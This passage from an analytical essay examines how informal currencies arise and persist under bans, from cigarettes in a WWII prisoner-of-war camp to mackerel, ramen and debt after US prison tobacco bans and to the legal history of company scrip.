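Radford thought that the camp's economy arose "not by conscious imitation" but from the prisoners' immediate needs, and textbooks have used his account to illustrate how money emerges from barter. Several scholars reject this use of his account. Desan (2010) argues in *Coin Reconsidered* that an outside power had already settled most of what a society must settle before it can have a currency. The captors kept order and decided how much freedom and shelter each man had. The Red Cross supplied free, standardised cigarettes, which may also have been the only bribe that guards reliably took. Berg adds that the prisoners had grown up with money and were re-creating what they knew.

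The dispute is part of a larger one about whether money grew out of barter. The anthropologist David Graeber cites his colleague Caroline Humphrey's conclusion that nobody has ever described a pure barter economy, let alone seen money emerge from one. In *Debt* (2011), Graeber argues that neighbours without coins mostly kept track of what they owed each other, and that barter was for strangers and enemies. Mises Daily's *Have Anthropologists Overturned Menger?* replies that there are documented cases of new moneys developing from barter, as the economist Carl Menger had proposed. *Agent-based modeling and the sociology of money* (2025) makes the related criticism that simulations based on Kiyotaki and Wright's model treat money as only a medium of exchange.

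The critics seem right that a camp full of people who had used money all their lives is poor evidence about people who never had. That objection matters much less for judging a ban, because anyone trying to get round one will already know what money is. The prisoners took about a month to turn a common good into a currency, without planning to.

### Rules made by the prisoners' own officers

The captors had not forbidden prisoners to trade with one another, so the case provides only limited evidence about enforcement. The Germans were focused on preventing escapes. The orders collected in the American Prisoners of War Information Bureau's *German Orders* forbid darts, as possible weapons, and stop canteens from selling cellophane envelopes and China ink, which prisoners had used in preparing escapes. The captors were apparently not worried about notice boards full of cigarette prices. Prisons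 that banned their inmates' currency are a harder test.

The camp's economic controls came from the British side. Around D-Day in June 1944, when food and cigarettes were plentiful, the prisoners' entertainments committee opened a restaurant with a band. To protect it from the next cigarette shortage, the restaurant and the shop issued a paper currency called the Bully Mark, after bully beef. The shop bought food with the notes, and both businesses accepted them as payment. Food in stock fully backed the notes. A Bully Mark was initially worth one cigarette, and it briefly seemed that paper might replace cigarettes as money.

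In August, Red Cross supplies of food parcels and cigarettes halved, and bombs hit the camp. The restaurant closed for a while. People no longer wanted to exchange scarce food for notes they could spend only on snacks and tea, and the shop filled with dried fruit and chocolate that the restaurant couldn't buy. The Bully Mark fell to four-fifths of a cigarette and then further, until only the restaurant would take it. It was then worth only what its issuer would sell for it, like the tokens that some employers issued to their workers.

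Radford insists the notes were sound, and every holder was eventually paid in coffee or prunes. Kiyotaki and Wright's condition explains why the notes failed as money anyway. Paper is easier to keep than cigarettes, but a prisoner who expected others to refuse the notes had no reason to accept them unless he wanted prunes.

The same officers tried to fix prices. The medical officer worried that some men were selling so much food that they were making themselves ill, and the Bully Mark needed stable prices to keep its value. With the Senior British Officer's backing, the shop published a scale of recommended prices and took over the notice boards, where it could cross out any advertisement whose price differed from the scale by more than 5%.

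The price scale worked for a while. The restaurant bought a lot of food, which kept prices near the scale, and most prisoners believed that everything had a "just price", roughly what it fetched when cigarettes were plentiful. They disapproved of anyone who charged a different price.

The August cuts changed which foods people wanted as well as how much they could pay. German margarine and jam had been worthless while Canadian butter and marmalade were plentiful, but now they had a price. The price of bread rose, while chocolate and sugar became cheaper. The officers were late to lower the official price scale, and they left the proportions between foods almost unchanged because the Bully Mark fixed them. A man who wanted to sell chocolate could wait for a buyer at the official price or sell it quietly for less.

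More and more prisoners sold quietly. Unusually, this black market was cheaper than the legal one, because cigarettes were scarce and the official prices had become too high. The shop crossed out more advertisements, and trade moved away from the boards. Eventually public opinion also turned against the official price scale, and the officers gave up on it.

Opinion had slowed the collapse, however. Several times prices stayed up for a while after cigarettes became scarce, because people were reluctant to undercut the scale. But hardly anyone bought at those prices, and trade revived only when sellers undercut it. Radford concludes that prices always ended up following the market rather than opinion. The restaurant's purchases had probably done more than disapproval to hold prices up, but it is hard to be sure because both weakened at about the same time.

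A ban on selling Red Cross toilet articles did hold. These were scarce, and the camp issued them only to men who needed them. The rules and the prisoners' opinion both supported the ban, in what Radford calls "unshakable harmony". The shop meanwhile sold surplus toiletries, such as those from parcels sent from home, so inspectors would often have had to know where an article came from to tell whether its sale was legal. That suggests the ban depended more on the prisoners than on inspection. A man who sold an issued article was also in effect admitting that he hadn't needed it, and he left less for someone who did.

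Radford gives this ban only a sentence and may not have known about secret sales. Still, the contrast with price control is plausible, because the prisoners thought it wrong to sell the toiletries at all, and few would have gained much by it. They had no objection to selling food, and a smoker with no cigarettes lost something every day he kept to the official price. The camp also temporarily banned trade in German rations after several heavy smokers became malnourished, but Radford doesn't record how well people obeyed.

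### Guards and the trade "over the wire"

The Germans put barriers between prisoners and the outside world, and between groups of prisoners. At Moosburg in Bavaria, a transit camp with up to 50,000 men, the British and Americans had to stay in their own compounds, but a sentry would always let one or two of them visit another compound in exchange for a few cigarettes. The French compound had stalls with known prices. Coffee extract was cheap among the tea-drinking English but sold for a high price there, and some of the visitors made small fortunes. Much of the coffee went "over the wire" to black-market cafés in Munich.

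Other prisoners resented these profits, so the British gave official representatives a monopoly on trade with the French and set a quota of goods for each group of beds. Elsewhere they organised trade with sentries in the same way, partly to keep it secret, but unauthorised traders broke the monopoly.

In February 1945 the German soldier who drove the ration wagon would trade a loaf of bread for a bar of chocolate. In the camp, a bar cost about 15 cigarettes and a loaf about 40, so anyone who knew about the driver could make about 25 cigarettes on each bar. As the news spread among traders, the price of chocolate rose and the price of bread fell a little, but the driver never brought enough loaves to close the gap.

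Other camps had similar arrangements. *Rackets and Resistance*, in *Episodes & Studies*, part of New Zealand's official war history, explains that prisoners offered guards cigarettes, cocoa, chocolate and soap, then blackmailed those who accepted, because a guard who had taken one bribe could not report the prisoners without exposing himself. In most camps for other ranks, cigarettes could buy anything, but in at least two officers' camps the Senior British Officer let only selected officers barter, and only for intelligence or escape equipment.

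In one case translated by the American Prisoners of War Information Bureau, a German court sentenced a private to death for taking cigarettes and chocolate from prisoners and letting them escape. Camps had to remind their guards of the case at least every three months. The private had done far more than trade, and nobody can know how many guards the example deterred. But severe penalties also gave prisoners more leverage over any guard who had already taken something, because he had more to lose if they reported him.

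### When the cigarettes ran out

The camp eventually lost its currency without anyone banning it. Red Cross cigarettes ran out in January 1945 and food parcels in February. Prices collapsed, and the notice boards filled with offers that nobody accepted. The shop handed out its capital of several thousand cigarettes, but this had no noticeable effect. Laundrymen either stopped work or asked to be paid in pounds or marks.

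The prisoners kept trading, though less than before, and a larger share of their trade was barter. For example, they came to swap a margarine ration directly for a treacle ration. Food was running out at the same time, so it is impossible to say how much of the decline came from losing the currency and how much from having little left to sell.

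## What happened when prisons banned the inmates' currency?

Unlike the captors in Radford's camp, American prisons took cigarettes away deliberately. The inmates already had no right to hold cash, and guards could search anyone at any time, yet the inmates kept trading. The prisons gave health as their reason, and their rules already forbade trading, but this is still the closest available test of a ban on holding assets under near-total surveillance.

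### No cash, and an account at the prison shop

Inmates of US federal prisons may not possess cash. Their wages, at most 40 cents an hour in 2008, and any money from relatives go into an account they can use only at the prison shop, or commissary. *Mackerel Economics in Prison Leads to Appreciation for Oily Fillets* (Scheck, 2008) reported that guards also limit how much each inmate can stockpile. Inmates caught bartering can end up in isolation and lose credit for good behaviour. *Mackerel* (2007), a first-person blog post, adds that federal rules forbid inmates to give or sell anything to one another, or to borrow from one another, and says this is surely the most widely violated rule in prison.

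This is close to a control ban on money with one permitted channel, but the channel delivers goods, which inmates can use as money. Inmates can also get around the limits on stockpiling by storing goods with another inmate, who is in effect a nominee. A former inmate told Scheck that a man at a federal camp in Pensacola ran a shop from his locker and rented half of someone else's when he ran out of room.

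The federal tobacco ban, often dated to 2004, came in two steps. From July of that year, a rule in the Federal Register (2004) limited inmates to smoking outdoors, except in religious ceremonies, and let wardens end outdoor smoking with a regional director's approval. All tobacco sales to inmates and all use by them ended on April 15, 2006, according to the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *Smoking/No Smoking Areas* (2015). Many states also passed bans.

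### From a grey market to a black one

The most useful study of these bans predates the federal ban. *Smoke 'em If You Got 'em* (Lankenau, 2001) draws on visits to ten jails and six prisons in eight states, including interviews and informal conversations with inmates and staff. Some facilities were changing their smoking rules or had just done so. Others were regarded as authorities on bans or were in regions where tobacco mattered to the economy. The sample was not random, and much of the before-and-after comparison relies on inmates' memories.

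Six of the sixteen facilities in Lankenau's study still allowed smoking. Dollars were forbidden there, so inmates used cigarettes as money, even though they were not supposed to trade cigarettes or give them away. *The economics of grey and black markets* (2010), a blog post that quotes the study at length, reports Lankenau's finding that officers had trouble enforcing this rule and rarely punished anyone.

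*Cancer Sticks in the Clink* (Koerner, 2011) quotes the study's best example, an inmate who rolled other people's tobacco. From a six-ounce can that cost $4, he made 200 cigarettes for the customer and kept two ounces as his fee. Those two ounces made another 100 cigarettes, which he could trade for a factory-made pack worth $2. He rolled two to seven cans a day, earning $4 to $14, while his official job as a janitor paid $16.50 a month. The officers in his dormitory often ignored the trade.

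Lankenau found that cigarettes changed from a currency into an expensive good where prisons banned tobacco. Before the ban, one inmate at a maximum-security prison spent about $15 a week on a carton. Afterward, he paid $60 to $70 a week for three cigarettes a day, or roughly $3 each. At that price, a cigarette is too valuable to trade for a load of laundry, and anyone who keeps a supply as savings risks punishment for each one.

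The trade also became more dangerous. A 60-year-old man who bought cigarettes with his pension told Lankenau that he had been robbed six times since the ban and never before it. He could hardly report the theft of something he wasn't allowed to have. Inmates who had sold drugs took up tobacco, with smugglers, middlemen and dealers much like those in a street drug market. Wardens often said that fewer illegal drugs were coming in, and attributed this to greater demand for cigarettes. Lankenau thought profit mattered just as much, because tobacco sold in such volume that it earned more than drugs.

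The black market grew more in some facilities than in others. Lankenau attributes the differences to the design of the building, how much inmates moved around inside and outside it, whether officers smuggled, and how seriously officers enforced the ban.

### Officers as suppliers

Under a tobacco ban the guards have the cigarettes, whereas in the prisoner-of-war camps the prisoners had them and used them to bribe the guards. The U.S. Department of Justice (2019) describes an inmate offering a federal prison teacher, a former correctional officer, $50 a pack shortly after the April 2006 ban. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Ashland Federal Corrections Officer Pleads Guilty to Smuggling Tobacco Products for Inmates* (2008), a senior officer in Kentucky took $19,200 over about fifteen months for supplying tobacco. He told an inmate to sell the cigarettes at $500 a carton,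 or $50 a pack.

In Filter's *Tobacco Bans in Our Prisons Are Rich Pickings for Me*, a pseudonymous Georgia prisoner describes from his own experience how banned tobacco was resold. During a ban in the mid-1990s, officers bought cartons for $16 and sold each pack for $10. The buyer then sold single cigarettes for $1, and some people re-rolled each one into three thinner ones that also sold for $1 each. A pack that cost an officer $1.60 could therefore bring in $60. Georgia dropped that ban and began another in 2010. On the first day, the writer sold hoarded packs for $35 each, and within a week the price reached $50.

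He was delighted whenever a warden caught one of the officers, because a pack could then sell for $100. He made money from this trade and plainly enjoys telling the story, so his figures may be too high. But they are consistent with the federal prices, and the effect he describes is what one would expect when buyers will pay more rather than go without, since each arrest removes a supplier and raises the reward for those who remain.

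Tobacco may also tempt officers who would never bring in heroin but see little wrong with selling someone a cigarette. Ethan Nadelmann, then head of a group that campaigns for more liberal drug laws, made this argument to Santo in *The Case for Smoking in Prison*. Staff in federal prisons can still smoke in designated outdoor areas, so an officer carrying a pack of cigarettes isn't obviously doing anything wrong.

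Some officers may also tolerate the trade because it helps keep order. Kalinich, in *The Inmate Economy*, a dissertation on a large Michigan prison, argues that a steady flow of contraband helps keep a prison stable, so both inmate leaders and guards have an interest in letting some of it continue. If that is right, a warden's order to enforce a ban strictly would make the officers' own work harder.

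### Mackerel, stamps and crisps

For everyday trade, inmates replaced cigarettes with other goods from the commissary. In much of the federal system, they used mackerel. It came in cans at first, then in foil pouches because wardens worried about inmates making knives from the cans. A pouch cost about $1, so it easily stood in for a dollar. At Lompoc in California, a haircut cost two "macks". One importer told Scheck that it had sold more than $1 million of mackerel for federal commissaries in 2007 but could not get even 99-cent stores interested in the fish.

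Mackerel's unpopularity as food was an advantage, because hardly anyone except weightlifters was tempted to eat his savings, whereas Radford's fellow prisoners had smoked the cigarettes they used as money. Inmates could pay for shoeshines and settle poker debts with mackerel, but they couldn't build lasting wealth with it because it was worth almost nothing outside. An inmate nearing release had to spend his stock or give it away.

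Prisoners also used stamps as a substitute, trading about half a book for a piece of fruit. Many prisons have since banned stamps for this reason, according to *How Prison Smoking Bans Created a Health Crisis*, a Washington State prisoner's first-person account in Filter. Administrators can keep banning such items, but each has a legitimate use, and prisoners could trade with whatever the commissary still sells.

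A new currency doesn't always emerge quickly. In July 2018, inmates from Graterford prison in Pennsylvania moved to a new smoke-free prison, Phoenix. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As Pa. prisons ban tobacco, new informal currencies arise* (2019) reports that a $5 pack of tobacco that survived the move fetched $60 worth of commissary goods. Eight months later, an inmate at Phoenix said people still hadn't settled on a single currency. They paid for a handmade greeting card with six or seven bags of chips, or sold shoes for ice cream tickets. Radford's fellow prisoners had settled on cigarettes in about a month, so the ban made trade clumsier, at least for a while.

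### Was it the ban or the food?

Between May 2015 and May 2016, the sociologist Michael Gibson-Light interviewed nearly 60 inmates and staff at a men's state prison in the American Sun Belt, where packets of ramen noodles had become the preferred currency. *Noodles Supplant Cigarettes as Prison Currency of Choice* (Everett-Haynes, 2016) reports that he attributes the shift away from cigarettes to the prison's food rather than to tobacco bans. He argues that inmates began to value cheap calories above everything else because the prison was giving them less food, and worse food, than before.

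*In America's prisons, ramen more precious than cigarettes* (Seamons, 2016) reports that the cost of a meal fell from $2 to $1.25 after a new vendor took over the catering in the early 2000s. Three hot meals a day became two, with a cold lunch on weekdays and no lunch at weekends. A packet of ramen cost 59 cents in the commissary but could be traded for five hand-rolled cigarettes worth $2. One inmate explained in KQED's *Ramen Noodles Are Now The Prison Currency Of Choice* that inmates judged one another's wealth by the soups in their lockers.

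Gibson-Light's main evidence against the tobacco explanation is that ramen was also spreading as money in prisons that had not banned tobacco. He takes this from other people's investigations, since he studied only one prison himself. Rising prices may also have driven inmates away from cigarettes. A former Pennsylvania inmate told the Inquirer that cigarettes had been good for small purchases when a pack cost $1. By 2019 a pack cost at least $6.78, about sixteen hours' pay in the best-paid prison jobs, which earned 42 cents an hour. Inmates there were already moving to sweets and chips before the statewide ban took effect.

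Hunger is a good explanation for why inmates used ramen as money, but a poor one for mackerel, which few people wanted to eat. The timing in federal prisons also suggests that the ban led to the switch to mackerel. A man who left federal prison in 2003 remembered inmates making the switch while the prisons prepared to phase out cigarettes, and suppliers saw demand for mackerel grow from 2004. A ban, high prices or poor food can probably each push cigarettes out of everyday trade. Nobody seems to have tested this properly by comparing prisons with similar food and prices, some with a ban and some without.

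### Debt, and who collects it

The Washington prisoner writes that cigarettes were the currency when he arrived in 1995, though people used debt for large purchases. After the state banned tobacco in 2004, he says, debt became the main currency for all contraband. Sellers would offer a new customer a friendly price, then credit, and let the balance grow for weeks or months before demanding full payment. Someone who couldn't pay might have to steal yeast from the kitchen, attack another debtor, or get a spouse to bring drugs to a visit. Creditors sold debts to one another, and prisoners still owed their debts after moving to another prison.

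This is one person's view of one state, but it describes a currency, debt, that a locker search can't find. Debt also has no fixed value, because the creditor decides how much a favour is worth, which gives him a kind of power that an inmate with a locker full of mackerel doesn't have.

Credit depends on someone enforcing debts, and no court will enforce a debt for smuggled tobacco. The political scientist David Skarbek argues in *The Social Order of the Underworld* (2014) that prison gangs grew because they solve this problem. When California's prisons were smaller, inmates knew one another or could ask around, so a man who didn't pay soon got a bad reputation. As the prisons filled with strangers, reputation was no longer enough. Under the gang system, a seller only needs to know which group a buyer belongs to. If the buyer defaults, his group must pay for him, make him work off the debt,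 or punish him. Otherwise other groups will refuse to deal with any of its members.

On this account, gangs have a business interest in order because riots lead to lockdowns, which stop sales. The account also explains how thousands of people who distrust one another can trade on credit. California's gangs are decades older than its tobacco ban, so the ban cannot have created them, though it gave them another good to sell. In The Daily Beast's *With Cigarettes Banned in Most Prisons, Gangs Shift From Drugs to Smokes*, a federal prisoner says the trade requires trusted associates, some muscle, and someone outside to handle the money.

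No one knows how much richer the bans made gangs. Nadelmann, who opposes the bans, conceded to Santo that there was no solid research on whether they enrich gangs or increase violence. Ohio's prisons director had reportedly ordered an inquiry into violence after the state's 2009 ban, but when Santo asked for the results, a spokesperson couldn't find any study.

### Payment outside the walls

The person outside matters because the largest payments no longer pass through the prison. Suppose one inmate sells another $200 worth of tobacco. The buyer calls his sister, and she sends $200 to the seller's cousin, who acts as the seller's nominee. Once the cousin has the money, the seller hands over the tobacco. The prison can inspect both men's commissary accounts and search both cells without finding any trace of the payment.

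The federal teacher's customer was already offering payment outside the prison in 2006, when he supplied contact details for associates who would pay. Payment apps have since made such payments quicker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *PICC Inmate Sentenced to Seven Years for Conspiring With Corrections Officer* describes a scheme at a Philadelphia jail in which an officer received over $11,400 through Cash App for bringing in drugs. Inmates paid the sellers in cash and through similar apps for as much as $69,000 worth of contraband. In another case at the same jail, the department says, an inmate told associates to pay both the officer who smuggled the goods and the man who bought and packed them.

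Smuggling by jail staff has continued. RLS Media (2026) reports that a New Jersey court sentenced a jail officer to five years in April 2026 for smuggling nicotine products, drugs and phones to an inmate in 2023 and 2024. The inmate's girlfriend paid the officer several thousand dollars per delivery.

An inmate with a smuggled phone can arrange deliveries and also directly control money outside the prison, where limits on what he keeps in his locker have no effect. The Georgia prisoner writes that he has mostly retired from tobacco and now trades shares from his phone.

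Payment apps put smugglers at a disadvantage because they keep records. Each transfer has a date, an amount and an account at each end, whereas a bag of mackerel leaves no evidence of who paid whom. Guards can't intercept payments made outside the prison, but prosecutors can demand a company's records once they suspect somebody. They still need a reason to suspect one small transfer among millions.

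### Where the bans held better

Studies of smoke-free prisons and jails have found non-compliance rates from 20% to 76%. England's ban is among the more successful. Between 2015 and 2018, its prison service ended smoking in all 103 closed prisons in England and Wales and confined it to outdoor shelters in the 15 open ones, which inmates may leave for work or overnight visits. *A Qualitative Study of the Implementation and Continued Delivery* (Jayes, Waddingham and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 28 people who had helped to run the policy.

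Fears of serious disorder had some basis, since hundreds of inmates rioted over a coming smoking ban in the Australian state of Victoria in 2015, but there was very little in England's closed prisons. Staff described cleaner air, and many thought there were fewer fires. *Smoke-free prisons in England* measured an average of 39 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre on prison landings three months before the ban. Jayes and colleagues cite significant reductions in second-hand smoke under complete bans, so the evidence for cleaner air doesn't rest only on staff impressions.

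Some tobacco remained in the prisons after the ban, and it became more valuable. Staff could sometimes smell it at night, and some inmates smoked tea bags or banana skins rolled in pages from a Bible. None of the interviewees were prisoners, and they had an interest in calling their own policy a success. Even so, the ban seems to have achieved its main purpose of reducing smoke.

Staff credited long preparation, help with quitting and dedicated teams, but above all the electronic cigarettes sold in the prison shop. Most smokers no longer needed the black market to get nicotine. In many of the American facilities that Lankenau studied, inmates had to quit abruptly or buy from a smuggler, and most chose to buy.

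The same substitute did not end informal money in Scotland, whose prisons also went smoke-free. Prison staff interviewed for *Challenges associated with e-cigarette use by people in custody in Scottish prisons* said that vaping products had replaced tobacco as a currency. Borrowers often had to repay more than they had borrowed, and some creditors bullied them. Debts may have grown faster than before, because lenders who could once hand over a pinch of tobacco now had to lend a whole bottle of e-liquid or a device.

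Severe punishment has also reduced tobacco smuggling. Filter's *How Iron Law of Prohibition Works in Prisons, Where Everything's Prohibited* describes a prison system where people faced months in isolation whether they smuggled in tobacco, heroin or guns. Within a couple of years they stopped bringing in tobacco and switched to goods that were more worth the risk. Federal prisons punished cigarettes much less than drugs, and the prisoner in The Daily Beast considered the penalty for cigarettes no deterrent at all.

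The clearest difference between prisons where bans worked and those where they failed is how often people cross the perimeter. England's partial ban failed in the open prisons, where inmates smoked in their cells at night and staff estimated that 70–90% of former smokers started again on arrival. Reception staff were giving newcomers a free pack of tobacco, papers and a lighter, which probably contributed. In Washington, cigarettes remained common contraband at work-release centres after synthetic cannabis had largely replaced them in prisons. Prison Legal News' *Smoke ’Em if You Got ’Em, Says Oklahoma DOC* reports that in 2010 Oklahoma allowed smoking again at twelve minimum-security prisons but kept its restrictions at higher-security ones, although the state cited health costs rather than smuggling.

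Most of the English interviewees wanted a complete ban in open prisons too. Some suggested that inmates returning from a day's work could hand in their tobacco at the gate, as they are supposed to do with their phones. Others thought it would be impossible to police, and the record of phones in American prisons supports their view.

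## What ended company scrip?

Laws against company scrip applied to the employers who issued it, whereas American prisons punished the people who held an unofficial currency. Scrip was a token, coupon or line of credit that an employer gave workers before payday or in place of cash, and redeemed in goods at its own store. It was one form of the truck system, an old name for paying wages in goods. In Appalachian mining camps, the only store usually belonged to the coal company, and according to Appalachian History's *Company Store Scrip* (2018), the practice lasted until the late 1950s.

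### From a coal order to cash

In Knoxville Iron v. Harbison (1901), the U.S. Supreme Court described one such scheme. The Knoxville Iron Company in Tennessee had about 200 employees. It paid cash once a month, on the Saturday nearest the 20th, for work done up to the end of the previous month, so workers waited roughly three to seven weeks for their money. A worker who couldn't wait could draw an order for coal against his wages on any Saturday afternoon, at 12 cents a bushel. The company paid about three-quarters of its wages this way.

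Suppose a labourer had earned $7.20 for six days' work. His order would be for 60 bushels of coal, but he needed money for food and rent, so he would sell it. At the going rate of 75 cents on the dollar, he would get $5.40, giving up a quarter of his week's pay to get the rest a few weeks early. The buyer got $7.20 worth of coal for $5.40, and the company sold more coal and made some profit on it.

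Employees earning $65 to $175 a month drew more orders, relative to their pay, than the lower-paid labourers did. Many other workers never drew one, and the company never required anyone to. But the company's own policy made workers wait a long time for cash.

Coal miners sold their scrip in much the same way. In West Virginia in 1908, saloons, independent shopkeepers and private individuals bought it for cash at 65 to 85% of its face value and spent it at the company store.

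### Did the stores cheat the miners?

Fishback (1986), in *Did Coal Miners “Owe Their Souls to the Company Store”?*, argues that miners were generally not in debt to the company store and that companies did not pay them entirely in scrip. Miners drew scrip as an advance and received the rest of their wages in cash on payday. Their usual situation was therefore different from that of the miner in "Sixteen Tons", a number one hit in 1955, who works all day and only gets deeper into debt to the store.

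Sources disagree on whether scrip was an advance on wages the miner had already earned. Appalachian History describes it as, in theory, an advance on unearned wages, which would make it easy to fall into debt. The *Report of the Committee on the Economic and Social Implications* (1936), on company stores and scrip, found that stores usually gave credit only against wages a worker had already earned, after checking how much the company still owed him. They sometimes made exceptions for illness or temporary unemployment. The committee's account fits Fishback's, and a miner who could draw only what he had earned could not fall far into debt.

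Fishback also found that company stores generally charged about the same as independent stores nearby. A mine that charged too much risked losing its workers to another mine, and one non-union operator cut store prices "to the bone" to attract men. Prices were higher at isolated mines, partly because of transport costs, though wages there may have been higher too. In one West Virginia district, extra freight explained about half of the price difference for flour but only 22% for oats.

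This is good evidence that companies didn't routinely overcharge miners at their stores. It doesn't show that scrip was harmless, because a miner who sold it for cash still lost 15 to 35% of its value. Fishback points out that these discounts don't measure overcharging, since miners often sold scrip to pay for things the company didn't offer. That seems right, but it also means that miners lost money because they couldn't spend scrip elsewhere, even when the store's prices were fair.

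### Why Britain added inspectors

Britain's first major law against truck dates from 1725, according to GlosDocs' *Truck Act 1831*. The 1831 Act replaced the earlier laws and protected workers in many more trades. But it set up no inspectorate, so enforcement depended on someone taking the employer to court, and the person with the best evidence was usually a worker whom the employer could dismiss.

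Britain's laws against truck worked poorly. In January 1892, a New Zealand newspaper in the archive Papers Past, explaining the colony's own new law, wrote that truck in Britain had "defied" the legislature for centuries. It added that before 1887, workers in some industries received none of their wages in coin.

The Truck Act of 1887 gave the government's inspectors of factories and mines the power to enforce the law. Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, shows that the Home Secretary agreed that September to bring the change to their notice. An inspector could act against an employer without losing his job, but he still had to find out about the offence. By 1898 the secretaries of miners' unions were complaining to inspectors on their members' behalf. Hansard shows that an MP asked that June whether the Home Office was telling inspectors to leave the men to sue for themselves. Those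 complaints were about fines employers deducted from wages, not payment in goods, but the question suggests that giving inspectors a power didn't guarantee that they would use it.

Employers could also get around a requirement to pay in coin by telling workers where they expected them to spend it. New Zealand's law therefore protected workers' freedom to choose where to spend their wages, as well as their right to be paid in coin. By 1936, sixteen American states had made it illegal to force employees to buy from a particular store.

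### What American courts would accept

Courts struck down many of the early American laws. In *Godcharles & Co. v. Wigeman* (1886), an ironworker sued for unpaid wages, and his employer argued that the store orders he had accepted counted as payment. An 1881 Pennsylvania law required wages in cash, but the state's Supreme Court struck it down, calling it "an insulting attempt to put the laborer under a legislative tutelage", and held that the orders counted. The court reasoned that a man could sell his labour for goods if he liked, just as his employer could sell iron.

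The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Laws Declared Unconstitutional* (1922) lists similar rulings. Courts in Missouri and Texas also relied on freedom of contract. Courts struck down West Virginia's law because it covered only mining and manufacturing, and two Arkansas laws because they exempted mines with fewer than twenty men. In 1892, Tennessee's supreme court struck down a law that made it a crime to refuse to redeem scrip in cash, reasoning that it came too close to imprisoning people for debt.

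Tennessee's legislature tried again in 1899 and dropped the criminal penalty. Employers could still issue coal orders, and workers could still buy coal with them. But anyone who held an order in good faith could demand its face value in cash, on a regular payday or after thirty days, and could sue if the employer refused. The law applied to every employer.

Samuel Harbison, a licensed securities dealer, sent agents to buy orders from Knoxville Iron's workers at 85 cents on the dollar, ten cents more than the old rate. He collected 614 of them, with a face value of $1,678, for which he would have paid about $1,426. The company refused to redeem them, so he sued. He won $1,702.66 including interest, and the case went to the U.S. Supreme Court, which upheld the law seven to two, according to the Tennessee Encyclopedia's *Knoxville Iron Company v. Harbison*.

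The labourer with a $7.20 order now got $6.12 for it instead of $5.40, without having to complain to anyone. This was only one dealer's price, and Harbison risked losing in court. After he won, other dealers could presumably afford to offer more. The Tennessee court had described the law, approvingly, as "neither prohibitory nor penal", and it may have worked better for that reason. No employee had ever asked the company to redeem an order in cash, whereas Harbison stood to profit from asking and had no job to lose.

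### Federal rules and a late case in Mexico

By 1936, about two-thirds of the states had laws on how employers could pay wages, and most of these laws required employers to redeem scrip at face value (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1936). The federal government acted more slowly. It had included scrip provisions in its retail trade codes, but by April 1935 it had postponed them yet again (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1935).

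The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 set a national minimum wage. According to *Payment in scrip or similar medium not authorized* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012), scrip, tokens and coupons are not a proper way to pay wages under the Act, although an employer may use them to keep count of what a worker has earned or received. The current version adds that the employer can count the reasonable cost of goods the worker has received towards the minimum wage, but not scrip he hasn't spent.

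Suppose the Act entitles a miner to $20, and he draws $12 in scrip. He spends $9 of it on goods that reasonably cost the company $8 to supply, and loses a token worth the other $3. The company can count only the $8 toward the $20, so it still owes him $12 in cash. Under this rule an employer could keep issuing scrip but could no longer gain from tokens that workers lost or never spent.

Mexico's 1917 constitution abolished company stores of this kind, but something like scrip later reappeared there as an electronic card. Walmart paid part of its Mexican employees' wages through the card, which worked only in its own shops, according to Global Issues' *'They First Asked if I Was Pregnant'* (2009). One worker challenged the arrangement, and in September 2008 Mexico's Supreme Court nullified the worker's employment contract, as JURIST's *Mexico Supreme Court orders Wal-Mart to stop paying workers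 in store vouchers* (2008) reports. The court relied on Article 123 of the constitution, which protects "dignified and socially useful work".

*Mexico's Supreme Court Slams Walmart's Labor Practices* (Agence France-Presse, 2008) reports that the judges compared Walmart's vouchers to those of the old company stores, but acknowledged that workers under the earlier system also had to pay high prices. The court therefore didn't need to find that Walmart was overcharging anyone. Walmart was Mexico's largest private employer, with 157,000 staff, so the issuer was easy to find.

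### Law, unions or somewhere else to shop?

The dates don't fit law very well as an explanation for scrip's decline, although it is the easiest explanation to document. The historian Lou Martin explains in ADP's *Coal company scrip paid to miners often left them deep in debt* that scrip was still abundant in remote areas until the middle of the twentieth century. That was decades after Harbison's victory, and scrip continued for almost twenty years after the federal Act. In Scotland, company stores began to disappear from the east around 1831 but remained common in Lanarkshire and Ayrshire, according to Mining Villages' *General Description of the Truck System*. Both regions were under the same Act, so local conditions must have mattered too.

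Unions let miners object without confronting their employers alone. In a 1935 court record hosted by Lone Dissent, a witness from the coal industry described a collective contract under which miners did not have to live in company houses or shop at company stores. Those terms directly addressed compulsion, but a miner free to shop elsewhere might still draw scrip because he needed money before payday.

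The third explanation, that cars and better roads took miners to other shops, is plausible. Fishback found that rival stores and mines kept prices down, and that isolated mines were the exception. But his evidence is about prices, and scrip could survive where prices were fair. At the stores of Stonega, a company that ran mines in Virginia, customers paid for 85 to 97% of purchases with coupons or on account. Scrip bought as much as cash there, so a miner had little reason to save his cash for the store.

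Stonega's profits are also evidence against giving federal law too much credit. Its stores made 10 to 15% on sales from 1910 to 1915, then about 6% from 1916 to 1929 and from 1937 to 1947. That drop came more than twenty years before the federal Act, which seems to have made little difference to profits.

Scrip probably persisted because miners had to wait for their wages. A miner who could get paid weekly, or borrow from someone other than his employer, would have had much less use for it. Several states tried to require more frequent paydays, but courts struck down a number of those laws as well. Appalachian History attributes the end of scrip to changes in the law and "changing economic realities", which is vague, but the evidence may not support anything more specific. Comparing when scrip disappeared at remote mines and at mines near towns would help separate the causes, but historians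 don't appear to have done so.

### Few issuers, many holders

Scrip was a convenient target for the law, even though the laws against it made slow progress. Knoxville Iron stamped its name on every order it accepted. An inspector or a court had to deal with only one company, which had an address and a payroll, and could ignore the 200 people who held its orders and whoever they sold them to. The companies tried to control the holders instead. Most companies in West Virginia forbade miners to sell scrip and could dismiss anyone who did, but saloons were still able to buy it.

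Issuers tried to conceal their involvement by using other people. An 1891 Illinois law, quoted in a case on the Caselaw Access Project, barred mining and manufacturing firms from having an interest in a truck store "directly or indirectly", which would cover a shop in a nominee's name. But a shop that accepted the company's scrip could hardly hide the connection from its customers, who had a reason to report it because they stood to get cash instead of scrip.

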